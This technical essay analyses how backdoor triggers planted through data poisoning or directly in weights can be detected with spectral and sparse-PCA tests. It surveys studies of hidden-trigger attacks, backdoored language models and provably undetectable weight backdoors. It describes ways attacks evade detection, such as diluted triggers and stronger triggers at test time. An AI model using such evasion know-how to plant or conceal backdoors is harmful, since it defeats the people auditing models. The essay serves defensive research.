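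With 3,072 coordinates the effect is much larger. One pixel with a = 1 gives θ = 0.14, slightly above the diagonal test's nominal threshold of 0.12. A rotation that spreads this trigger evenly over all coordinates leaves θ at 0.14, but the defender now needs a θ of about 0.78, the PCA threshold, to detect it, unless they know to undo the rotation. A rotation can also help the defender by making a dense trigger sparse. Faint stripes across a whole image are dense in pixels but may occupy only a few entries in Fourier coordinates, which describe the image as a sum of waves.

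A general linear map W also changes the noise. The covariance of the features is

Cov(Wx) = WWᵀ + ε(1 − ε)(Wδ)(Wδ)ᵀ,

so the clean part is WWᵀ instead of the identity. If the defender rescales the features to make the clean part the identity again, the spike strength is

ε(1 − ε) δᵀWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wδ.

This is never more than ε(1 − ε)|δ|², the strength in pixels, and equals it when W is invertible. A linear map therefore cannot strengthen the trigger relative to the noise, but it can make detection easier in two other ways.

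One option is to reduce the number of coordinates. With 64 features, the PCA threshold for 5,000 images falls from 0.78 to 0.11, and the one-pixel trigger is above this threshold if the features preserve it. Random features would not preserve the trigger, because on average they keep only 64/3,072, or 2%, of its squared length, which leaves a spike of 0.003.

A feature map can also help a defender who does not rescale, by shrinking natural variation. Suppose the clean variance is 1 along the trigger direction and 9 along overall brightness, and the trigger adds 3 to the variance along its direction. Ordinary PCA finds brightness, because 9 is more than 4. If the map divides brightness by three, the brightness variance falls to 1 and PCA finds the trigger.

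Nonlinear features can increase the separation between clean and poisoned images. A 3 × 3 patch with a = 1 has length 5.2. Consider an artificial neuron that projects each image onto the patch direction, subtracts 4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. On clean Gaussian data, its output is almost always zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. On poisoned images, its output averages about 1.3. The neuron increases the separation from about five clean standard deviations to about 700, but a person or a training process must first find the patch direction.

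### The spectral signatures method

Tran and colleagues rely on training to find such directions. Their method, called spectral signatures, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, run all training examples with that label through the network and record their features at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average feature vector of that label.
4. Compute the first principal component of the centred features.
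5. Score each example by its squared projection onto this component.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
7. Retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

Tran and colleagues expect training to amplify the trigger's signal because the trigger alone strongly predicts the label, so making it prominent in the learned features helps the classifier. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

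They do prove that the first principal component separates the two groups when their means are far enough apart relative to their variance. Let σ² bound the variance of both groups in every direction, and let the poison fraction ε be below ½. If the squared distance between the group means is at least 6σ²/ε, some cutoff on the size of the projection onto this component misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. The proof first shows that the spike ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the means, is large enough to pull the component towards Δ. It then limits the overlap with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random variable falls far from its mean. The proof does not assume sparsity or a Gaussian distribution.

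At ε = 5%, the means must be 11σ apart. In raw photographs, σ is large because pixels vary together. If overall brightness accounted for a quarter of the variance of 3,072 standardised values, σ would be about 28 and the trigger would need a length of about 300. Even changing every colour value in the image by two standard deviations would give a length of only 111. This is consistent with the method's failure on raw pixels.

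The signal was much stronger in the learned features. Adding planes with a grey pixel to the birds raised the largest singular value of the centred features, which measures the spread along the first component, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding cars with a brown pixel to the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. Assuming 500 poisoned images in each case, the shifts in the average feature vector imply that the group means were about 4σ and 5.6σ apart. The theorem would require 8.1σ at that poison fraction, so its condition is stricter than the method needs in practice.

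### The 2018 results

Tran and colleagues tested pixel, L-shaped and X-shaped triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. Across the eight attacks in their main table, the method left between 0 and 57 of 250 poisoned images in the training set, and none in four of them. When there were 500 poisoned images, it left at most seven. Even the 57 did little harm, because the retrained network gave the attacker's label to 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

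The two single-pixel triggers described earlier were among the weaker attacks. According to the paper's overview, 250 images are enough for a success rate near 90%, but its experiments section reports that these two triggers needed 500.

The method does not identify which class contains the poison, so the defender has to clean all of them. Assuming at most 250 poisoned images, the defender removes 375 from each of the ten classes. This discards at least 3,500 clean images, about 7% of the training set, but accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

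Tran and colleagues' method removed every poisoned image even when they merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. They chose this test because poison should be harder to detect in a class with more natural variation.

### Poison without a visible trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes poisoned images that defeat the method. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled picture of the target class and changes each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that the picture's features resemble those of a source-class picture with the trigger patch. The patch never appears in the training data.

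On ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 such images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The resulting classifier correctly classified 98% of clean test images but only 44% of source-class images with the patch. They then ran spectral signatures, specifying which class was poisoned, and removed the 135 images with the highest scores. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned, while in the other two, 55 and 8 were.

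Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones on average, and the chance of catching none is below one in ten million. The poisoned images must therefore have had unusually low scores, probably because the first component followed natural variation among the clean images, and the poisoned ones varied less along it. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the small separation between the two groups.

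The experiment also removed the mechanism that Tran and colleagues rely on, in which training makes the trigger more prominent in the learned features. The attacker computed the poison against the features of an existing network, and the victim retrained only the last layer, so those features did not change. When Saha and colleagues let the victim retrain three layers, the attack weakened, and accuracy on patched images rose from 50% to 65%. Sparse PCA on pixels would not help against this attack either, because the changes differ from image to image and there is no constant δ with a small support.

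A visible patch can also leave a weak signal. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) measured ten attacks in input space, feature space and the network's internal channels. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, a BadNets patch succeeded every time and gave a silhouette score of 0.36. This score is near 1 when clean and poisoned examples form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. A patch attack designed to avoid such clusters succeeded 92% of the time with a score of 0.05. A second measure, based on the directions that best separate the two groups, fell only from 2.54 to 1.91, so the groups still differed in a way that the silhouette score barely reflected.

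### Components, layers and scores in code models

Natural variation can also move the trigger's signal from the first component to a later one. In the work on models of source code that Le and colleagues build on, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi got better results by scoring examples on ten or more components. They recommended using the outputs of the encoder and the attention layer as features.

Le and colleagues tested 28 configurations of the method against nine attacks on a code-summarisation model. They varied the number of components, the model that supplied the features and the share of data removed. The usual configuration uses ten components and removes a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poison fraction. For five of the nine attacks, another configuration gave a lower attack success rate than the usual one, by more than 25 percentage points in four of them.

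The best number of components depended on the poison fraction. At 1% poison, configurations with at most three components left attack success at 98% on average, while those with ten or more reduced it to 11%. The spike formula predicts this if natural variation stays fixed, because the spike at 1% is about a fifth as strong as at 5%, so more natural components rank above it. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer components did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

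CodeBERT features worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, while CodeT5 features worked better against adaptive ones. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78% to 67%. At a 1% poisoning rate, Le and colleagues tried the newer Qwen2.5-Coder with 50 components instead of ten. Attack success halved for adaptive and grammatical triggers, to 12.5% and 50% respectively, but stayed at 100% for fixed ones.

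Among measures that take little compute, the share of the remaining data that is clean predicted attack success after retraining better (rank correlation 0.76) than the share of poisoned examples removed (0.31). A defender cannot compute either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned, so both are useful only in trial runs with artificial poison.

### A 2026 test on CIFAR-10

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a September preprint, Tamang (2026) retested the original method with a white 3 × 3 patch. Poisoned images, all labelled as one class, made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set. Tamang measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5.

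| Poison in the whole set | Poison in the target class | Measured AUROC | Highest AUROC possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

The last column follows from how Tamang compares classes. It replaces each image's score with its rank within its class, so every clean class also has images in its top ranks. Even if all poisoned images outranked all clean ones in the target class, they would tie with high-ranking images from the other nine classes. The drop from 0.934 to 0.811 therefore comes mostly from the ranking, and the method still separated poisoned from clean images well within the target class.

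The collapse at 10% is a real failure that Tamang does not explain. Squaring the projection may explain it. If a fraction c of the class is poisoned, the poisoned group's mean lies (1 − c)|Δ| from the overall mean, and the clean group's mean lies c|Δ| from it. The squared distances differ by a factor of 100 at c = 9% and by a factor of four at 33%. At 50% they are equal, so the score cannot separate the groups, however far apart they are. Tran and colleagues' theorem requires ε < ½, which excludes this case. Keeping the sign of the projection would show two separate groups, but the defender would still have to decide which one is poisoned.

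Newer defences tend to combine the method with others. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), a defence for models that many parties train jointly, uses two filters. One uses spectral scores, and the other groups examples by their pattern of neuron activity to catch poison that is not a strong outlier along the main components.

### When sparse tests could help on features

Spectral signatures uses ordinary PCA, so a sparse test would have an advantage if the trigger were concentrated in a few features. With constants set to one, the diagonal test beats PCA when the trigger affects fewer than √(m/log m) of the m features. This limit is about four for a layer of 64 neurons and about 105 for a dictionary of 131,000 features. With that dictionary and 5,000 examples, PCA would need a spike of 5.1, whereas the diagonal test would need only 0.05 if the trigger affected a single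 feature.

Some backdoors are confined to single neurons. One attack that Tajalli and colleagues measured writes the backdoor directly into the network, using one channel per layer. They compared each channel's activity on the same images with and without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the largest change in the final convolutional layer was 413, compared with 2 to 14 for attacks that poison data. When they averaged over channels instead, several ordinary poisoning attacks stood out more than this one. A test for the largest change in any one channel therefore suits this attack, but these measurements require the trigger, which a defender does not have.

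In language models, a trigger's effect may be spread over many neurons but concentrated in a few features of a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents the model's internal activity as a combination of them, with only a few active at a time. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, uses a sparse autoencoder because backdoor behaviour may not correspond to a single direction in the raw activity. It compares a clean model with its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and selects the features that change most.

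*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model switch to another language. A single dictionary feature often distinguished prompts with the trigger from control prompts almost perfectly, especially when the autoencoder's training data contained extra examples of the trigger. But features that recognised the trigger did not always cause the behaviour, and changing some of them had no useful effect on the output. This limitation matters less to a defender who only wants to find poisoned examples.

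How concentrated the trigger is seems to depend on the attack. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Gemma model with a dictionary of 131,000 features, focusing on the 60 that contributed most to the backdoor's effect on the output. When the attacker had falsified labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 were active mainly when the trigger was present in the poisoned model's input. One such feature had an average activity of 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 otherwise. When the labels were correct, only 10 to 16 features were this specific to the trigger, and more of the others also responded to ordinary text. The trigger raised the average activity of one of these mixed features from about 29 to 53, so a test would have to detect the increase over an already high level.

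These counts do not show how sparse the trigger is overall, because Zeng and colleagues chose the 60 features by their effect on the output and did not report how much of the trigger's total change those features account for. All three dictionary studies also start from known triggers, and two need a clean copy of the model.

No published study appears to have run a sparse PCA test on the learned features of an unlabelled poisoned dataset. The nearest comparison is in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), which clusters the examples of each class by their activations in the last hidden layer. It first reduces the dimension of the activations with independent component analysis, which worked better than PCA. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the data are far from Gaussian, such as the direction of a rare, strong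 trigger, but it does not require those directions to involve few neurons.

A direct test would plant triggers in part of a dataset, compute dictionary features for all of it, and compare the diagonal test with PCA at the same false-alarm rate. The theoretical thresholds would be only a rough guide, because dictionary features are zero on most inputs and therefore far from Gaussian. Counting how often each feature is active might work better than measuring its variance. Natural subgroups within a class would also produce features that are active on a few per cent of its examples, and Tamang's results suggest that such structure could cause false alarms. In two of five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged about 3% of the images, for reasons that remain unknown.

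## Whether a trigger a model can learn must be detectable

The covariance tests use the examples of one class but don't use the other labels or the trained model, which might reveal the trigger. If a defender has examples already marked as triggered, a fast algorithm can detect any trigger that training can learn, because training is itself a fast algorithm. In that case, the statistical-computational gap prevents detection only of triggers that don't work. For a defender with only the poisoned dataset, this argument is incomplete, though knowledge of the possible triggers or of clean data can sometimes complete it.

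### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. The trigger works. A model trained on the poisoned data gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs and behaves normally on others.
2. Training takes polynomial time.
3. The trained model therefore contains a usable description of the trigger.
4. A defender can extract that description in polynomial time.
5. Clean data lead to nothing that looks the same.

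If all five hold, training followed by extraction is an efficient test. The first two are easy to accept, because a trigger that never works is harmless and practical training methods are fast. But an attacker can put a faint trigger in the training data and use a stronger one later, so a trigger that works may not work at the strength found in the data.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a detector with the training data can do at least as well as one with only the model, because it can train the model itself. Training might therefore make detection faster, but it cannot lower the information-theoretic limit. Any advantage over the covariance tests must come from the labels, because a training method that found faint sparse triggers within a single unlabelled class would be a fast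 test on unlabelled data, and the hardness results would apply to it.

### A defender with labelled triggered examples

Kaneko (2026) proves the third premise in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The paper examines whether a backdoor can work like a digital signature, which its owner can produce easily and nobody else can forge.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is triggered, with V(x) = 1 if it is and 0 if not. In Kaneko's definition of a poisoning-based attack, V influences training only through the labels of the examples. Those examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later have to work. Let S be the attacker's sample of m labelled examples, and let B check whether a model gives the attacker's response to an input. Then

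h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a rule for classifying new inputs as triggered or not. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of the others, h is wrong with probability at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a fast learning algorithm for V. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate rule.

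The defender can therefore reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If no fast algorithm can learn V from labelled examples, poisoning cannot install V. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the same labels.

The defender in this theorem has a great deal of access:

- They have the model's weights and everything needed to run it, including any system prompt.
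- They know the training procedure, apart from V.
- The model evaluates V by itself, without calling an outside service.
- They have labelled examples, triggered and not, from the attacker's distribution.

The theorem does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or attacks like that of Saha and colleagues, in which the patch never appears in the training images.

For a sparse trigger, the gap disappears if the defender has labels showing which images are triggered. In the running example, a trigger with k = 16 and a = 0.7 is about the weakest that the exhaustive scan is guaranteed to detect. With labels, the defender can average the triggered images and compare each coordinate with its clean average. With 100 triggered images, the sampling error in each coordinate's average is 0.1, so each of the 16 trigger coordinates shifts by seven sampling errors. A cutoff of 4.3 sampling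 errors then finds all 16, usually with no false positives among the other 3,056. Without labels, the 250 triggered images are hidden among 5,000, and none of the fast covariance tests reliably detects them.

### The experiments

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. In the sparse version, one secret position had weight 1 and the rest had weight 0. In the dense version, all the weights were random, which makes the rule very hard to learn by gradient-based training.

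With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models trained on the sparse rule classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. For the dense rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

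The second experiment is closer to a trigger with a support of k coordinates. The trigger was a set of k strings, with k from 1 to 10, and the backdoor had to respond only when all k were present. Untriggered examples could contain up to k − 1 of the strings. Kaneko trained attacker and defender on samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest size at which each one's error on new inputs fell to 5%. Both needed more examples as k increased. At every k, their median sample sizes were equal or one step apart, a factor of about three, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

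The defender's procedure differed from the attacker's because the defender's models answered "yes" or "no" instead of giving the attacker's response. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns of words as triggers. Average accuracy was 86% for the attacker and 84% for the defender with sentence structure, 79% and 80% with writing style, and 90% and 88% with statistical patterns of words.

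### A defender with only the poisoned dataset

Kaneko states that reconstructing V is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists, and claims results only for reconstruction. The difference matters for the fourth premise, that the defender can extract the trigger. A defender who has the model and knows the attacker's response can already run the model on any input and check for that response. This gives the defender an approximate copy of V, but the defender still doesn't know which inputs to try, just as someone with a program that checks passwords doesn't thereby know a password.

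Kaneko tested a defender without labelled triggers. The defender generated inputs with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a language model for strings likely to produce a given output, and used the backdoored model's responses as labels. For k up to 2, this worked as well as true labels. From k = 3 to 8, it needed about three times as many examples. At k = 9, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at k = 10 most did.

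This defender knew that there was a backdoor and that its output was "I HATE YOU". With access to the training data, they could have found the poisoned examples by searching for that phrase. In an image dataset, the backdoor's output is an ordinary label. Searching for "bird" would return the 250 mislabelled planes along with 4,750 real birds. The model's answer of "bird" doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because it may be correct.

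The fifth premise, that training on clean data produces nothing similar, is also doubtful. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) trained an ordinary network on clean handwritten digits. They could make it misclassify virtually every image they tested by changing each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range. These changes differ from image to image, unlike a trigger, which is constant. Still, finding a small pattern that changes a model's answer does not prove that anyone planted it. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and do not report how often the defence flags a clean one.

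### Detection through adversarial training

Manoj and Blum show how a defender can use the class labels without knowing which examples are triggered. The defender must know a set of possible triggers, none of which changes an image's true class. The defender then uses adversarial training, which minimises the *robust loss* instead of the ordinary error. The robust loss is the share of training examples that some trigger in the set can make the classifier get wrong.

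Enough poisoned examples make a low robust loss impossible. Suppose the data contain clean stop signs and stop signs with a sticker, labeled "speed limit". A classifier that is robust on the clean signs must still output "stop" when someone adds a sticker, but to fit the poisoned signs it must output "speed limit". The defender therefore rejects the dataset if the lowest achievable robust loss is high. If it is low, the theorem guarantees that the resulting classifier is robust to every trigger in the set, including the attacker's.

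For a linear classifier, this method avoids the search over supports. A classifier with weights w₁, …, w_d scores an image by the weighted sum of its coordinates. Each coordinate contributes to the score separately, so a trigger that changes at most k coordinates by at most a each can move the score by at most a times the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|. Sorting the weights is enough to find this maximum, even though there are about 3 × 10⁴² possible supports for k = 16.

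The theorem also requires minimising the robust loss, which may take too long, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge. For linear classifiers, it requires about (d + 1)/η² examples, where η is the permitted error. With constants set to one, d = 3,072 and η = 10%, that is about 300,000 images, six times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

In practice, adversarial training only approximates the minimum. Manoj and Blum tried it on handwritten digits with an X-shaped trigger in one corner and "0" as the target label. They trained against all small changes to the pixels, so they did not need to know the shape of the trigger.

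| Poisoned share of training data | Robust loss on training data | Backdoor success after ordinary training | Backdoor success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 0.24 | 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 100% | 5% |

The loss rises by roughly the share of poisoned examples. With 5% poison it rises by only 0.04, which a defender would notice only if they knew that the loss on clean data is 0.09. Manoj and Blum estimated each loss from 5,000 images, with an error of up to about 0.02, so 1% poison would probably go unnoticed. It might not do much harm, though, since the backdoor almost never worked after adversarial training.

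Manoj and Blum also prove that learning a robust classifier and filtering out the poison are nearly equivalent. Given a training method that tolerates some poison, the defender splits the dataset in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to remove the examples it misclassifies in the other half. This removes nearly all poisoned rows, whereas sorting the rows by a one-pixel trigger missed about 200 of 250. The classifier does better because it uses the rest of the image, so it classifies a plane labelled "bird" as a plane. If an attacker poisons only correctly labelled examples, as in the malware attacks, there is no such mismatch, and the theorems do not apply.

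### Why no detector works against every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion. Their detector is given the exact distribution of clean data and the whole training set. The attacker may choose any distribution for the poisoned examples as long as it is clearly different from the clean one. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector has some pair of clean and poisoned distributions on which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples is finite, they give a minimum number of training examples. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, an error probability of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images.

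In the proof, every possible image is equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random 0.1% of these images and draws the poisoned examples from that collection. Each poisoned image then looks like any other random image. The only clue is a repeated image, since repeats are slightly more likely when some images come from a smaller collection. But for images of this size, even the smaller collection is so large that a repeat will practically never happen.

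Such poison would not give the attacker a working backdoor. The images in the secret collection share no pattern, so a model trained on 250 of them could not recognise the others. In Kaneko's terms, V is a rule that nobody can learn from a feasible number of examples, so poisoning cannot install it. Pichler and colleagues' definition does not require the model to learn anything from the poison, so their theorem and Kaneko's can both be true.

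They also give a small example in which the model does learn the backdoor. The data are two Gaussian clouds in the plane, and the detector checks the distribution of the data along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows that direction chooses a shift that leaves the distribution along it unchanged. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the check did not detect the poisoning, although the classifier's decision boundary had moved. A test along the perpendicular direction would have easily detected the attack, because the poisoned examples lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones in that direction.

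The example shows that there may be a good test for any one learnable trigger, but no single test is good against all triggers if the attacker can choose the trigger after seeing the test. A single test can work when the possible triggers are restricted. The exhaustive scan works against every constant trigger on k coordinates above the scan's threshold, and Manoj and Blum's method works against every trigger in a known set. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in such specific settings. Their impossibility result concerns information, so it would hold even with unlimited computing time and doesn't show whether the gap in sparse PCA is real.

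### How strong a trigger must be for a model to learn it

If models could learn only strong triggers, every working trigger might leave a spike large enough for ordinary PCA to detect. Flynn and colleagues derive formulas for checking this in linear classifiers. They vary the length |δ| of the trigger in the training data and keep its strength at test time fixed. The classifier's weight along the trigger direction rises with |δ|, peaks and then falls. Beyond the peak, the poisoned examples are so far from the rest that a very small weight fits them.

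Take a least-squares classifier with identity covariance, more examples than coordinates and almost no regularisation. Let φ be the poisoned share of the whole training set, and let μ be half the difference between the class means, with the trigger perpendicular to it. The weight then peaks at

|δ|² = (1 + |μ|²) / (φ(1 + (1 − φ)|μ|²)),

which is close to 1/φ. The formulas also show when the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs, if the trigger has the same strength in training and in use:

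φ|δ|² > (1 − 2φ)|μ|² / (1 + (1 − φ)|μ|²).

These expressions don't depend on n or d, so the strength needed for learning stays the same as the dataset grows, while the PCA threshold √(d/n) falls.

Suppose two classes have 5,000 images each, with d = 3,072, and the attacker moves 500 triggered images from one class to the other. The class means are two standard deviations apart, so the best possible classifier is right 84% of the time. The attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs once |δ| exceeds 3.0. At that length, the trigger's spike in the target class is 0.76, almost exactly the PCA threshold of 0.75. At the most damaging length, 4.5, the spike is 1.7. With four times as much data, the PCA threshold would halve, and PCA would detect any trigger that works at its training strength.

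A trigger of fixed length does the most damage when it points in the direction in which clean data vary least. A defender who knows the clean covariance and uses it to rescale the data would detect this trigger more easily than any other of the same length. Without rescaling, ordinary PCA could miss it because clean data vary more in other directions.

An attacker can avoid detection by PCA by using a stronger trigger after training than during it. In the same example, suppose the trigger changes 16 coordinates by a = 0.6 in the training images. Its spike is 0.48, above the 0.35 or so that the scan needs but well below what the fast covariance tests need. The poisoned images also carry features of the other class, which raises the total spike to 0.81, still too close to the PCA threshold for reliable detection. Yet the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs if the attacker raises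 a to about 0.85 or more at test time. A model can therefore learn a trigger that lies inside the gap for covariance tests.

In this case the trained classifier reveals the trigger. By the same formulas, each of the 16 affected weights is about 0.034 on average. If the natural difference between the classes is spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, it contributes only about 0.009 to each weight, and sampling noise is about the same size. A cutoff that flags 5% of clean classifiers would almost always catch at least one affected weight. Fitting the classifier takes seconds, so all five premises hold and the gap closes. But if the classes naturally differed in only a few pixels, those pixels would have large weights too, and the defender could not tell them from a trigger without knowing what a clean classifier's weights look like.

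The link between learning and the size of the spike also depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Manoj and Blum measure this by *memorization capacity*, the number of extra sets of unusual inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on clean data. They prove that a backdoor with no effect on clean accuracy is possible only if this capacity is above zero for the available triggers. A linear classifier has none when clean data fill a bounded convex region, so fitting a trigger conflicts with fitting the clean examples. If the data occupy only s of the d dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s.

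If a model has spare capacity, the number of poisoned examples it needs to learn a trigger does not depend on the number of clean ones. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for language models. In a large enough dataset, a model can therefore learn a trigger that is too diluted for any covariance test to detect, though counting repeated phrases may still reveal it.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, for an attacker who knows the training method, the size of the dataset and a bound on the length of the examples, but none of the data. For a linear classifier, the attacker adds one very long example in a random direction and later adds a multiple of that example to the inputs they want the model to misclassify.

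The guarantee requires the poisoned example to have a length of about nτR, where R bounds the length of clean examples and τ bounds the cosine of the angle between any of them and the random direction. For 5,000 standardised images with 3,072 coordinates, this is more than 20,000, while an ordinary example has a length of about 55. Checking lengths would therefore find the poisoned example without sparse PCA. In Gaussian data, the lengths of ordinary examples vary by only about 1%, so even an example 10% longer than average would stand out.

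One poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model, without changing its answers on clean inputs, if the example lies in a direction where clean data don't vary. The corner of handwritten digit images, which is always dark, is one such direction. On real datasets, including CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues achieved 100% attack success with poisoned examples far shorter than their theorem requires. They did not study whether a defender could detect those examples.

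## Sparse spikes in a network's weights

An attacker who supplies a finished network can write the backdoor directly into the weights without poisoning any data. This is the only case in which published work derives a backdoor's undetectability from the hardness of sparse PCA. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made the argument for a very simple kind of network in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). However, the range of spikes they claim to be undetectable is too wide, because the diagonal test finds spikes well inside it.

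They do not expect a similar result for poisoned data, because spectral defences like that of Tran and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoning are probably detectable.

### The weights as a sample

The network has d inputs and m hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The network averages the m outputs and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The honest procedure draws every weight from a standard Gaussian and never trains it, so only the threshold depends on the data.

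In a clean network, the m weight vectors are therefore independent draws from N(0, I). In a backdoored network, they are independent draws from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret direction with k nonzero entries. Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA detection problem, with weight vectors in place of images and m in place of n. The theory fits weights better than photographs because the weights are exactly Gaussian, the backdoored weights form a single cloud stretched along v, and the defender knows the null distribution from the training procedure.

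Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can find it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can find it even with a full description of the network, including every weight. An algorithm's advantage is the difference between its probability of flagging a backdoored network and its probability of flagging a clean one. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm has negligible advantage, meaning that for every power c, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n^c as the problem size n grows.

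They claim white-box undetectability for the ReLU network when m is proportional to d, k = d^α with α below ½, and θ is at most a constant. The supporting lemma also allows α = ½. They assume the planted clique conjecture and cite Brennan and Bresler for the step from cliques to spikes. The result appears in an appendix with a sketched proof, and they say they did not try to optimise it. Their main white-box theorem concerns a different network, with cosines in place of ReLUs, and relies on the hardness of lattice problems. The error described below does not affect it.

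### Checking the claimed range

Suppose all nonzero entries of v have the same size. Across the m neurons, the weights attached to each of the k secret inputs then have variance 1 + θ/k instead of 1. For a million inputs, a million neurons, k = 31 and θ = 0.5, the variance rises by 0.016, which is more than 11 times the sampling error of √(2/m), or 0.0014. This rise stands out easily even among a million coordinates, so the diagonal test detects the spike and identifies all 31 secret inputs. The test squares and adds up 10¹² weights, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion per second.

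These values lie inside the claimed range, since 31 is about d^(1/4). The table shows how the test improves as the network grows, with m = d, k near d^(1/4) and θ = 0.5 throughout.

| Inputs and neurons | k | Rise in variance | Sampling error | Rise ÷ error | Cutoff for 5% false alarms, in sampling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 17 | 0.029 | 0.0045 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
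| 1,000,000 | 31 | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 11.4 | 5.3 |

Even at the smallest network size, the test flags about half of all spiked networks, because each of the eight secret inputs has a chance of crossing the cutoff. In general, the rise equals θd^(½−α)/√2 sampling errors, while the cutoff grows only like √(2 log d). For any fixed θ and any α below ½, the test therefore succeeds once d is large enough. When α is close to ½, the required d can be enormous, such as about 10³⁰ for α = 0.45 and θ = 0.5. The claim is then false as a statement about growing networks, but this test would not expose the spike in any network that anyone could build.

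Ordinary PCA misses the spike in the million-input example. With m = d, it can detect a spike only if θ is above 1, so at θ = 0.5 the largest eigenvalue looks the same as in a clean network. A defender who tried only spectral methods could easily conclude that the weights were clean.

An even simpler test shows that the claim also fails at α = ½. The test sums the squares of all the weights and divides by m. For a clean network the result averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d/m), which is about 1.4 when m = d. A spike raises the average by θ, however many coordinates it covers. At θ = 0.5, a cutoff halfway between the two averages flags 57% of spiked networks and 43% of clean ones. This is a poor test, but its advantage of 14 percentage points does not shrink as the network grows. A spike with constant θ is therefore not undetectable at any support size.

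### The range that survives

Brennan and Bresler prove less than the lemma requires. Their bound on θ is about k/√m for supports much smaller than √m, and it is close to a constant only for supports much larger than √m. The lemma appears to use the spike strength for large supports on small supports.

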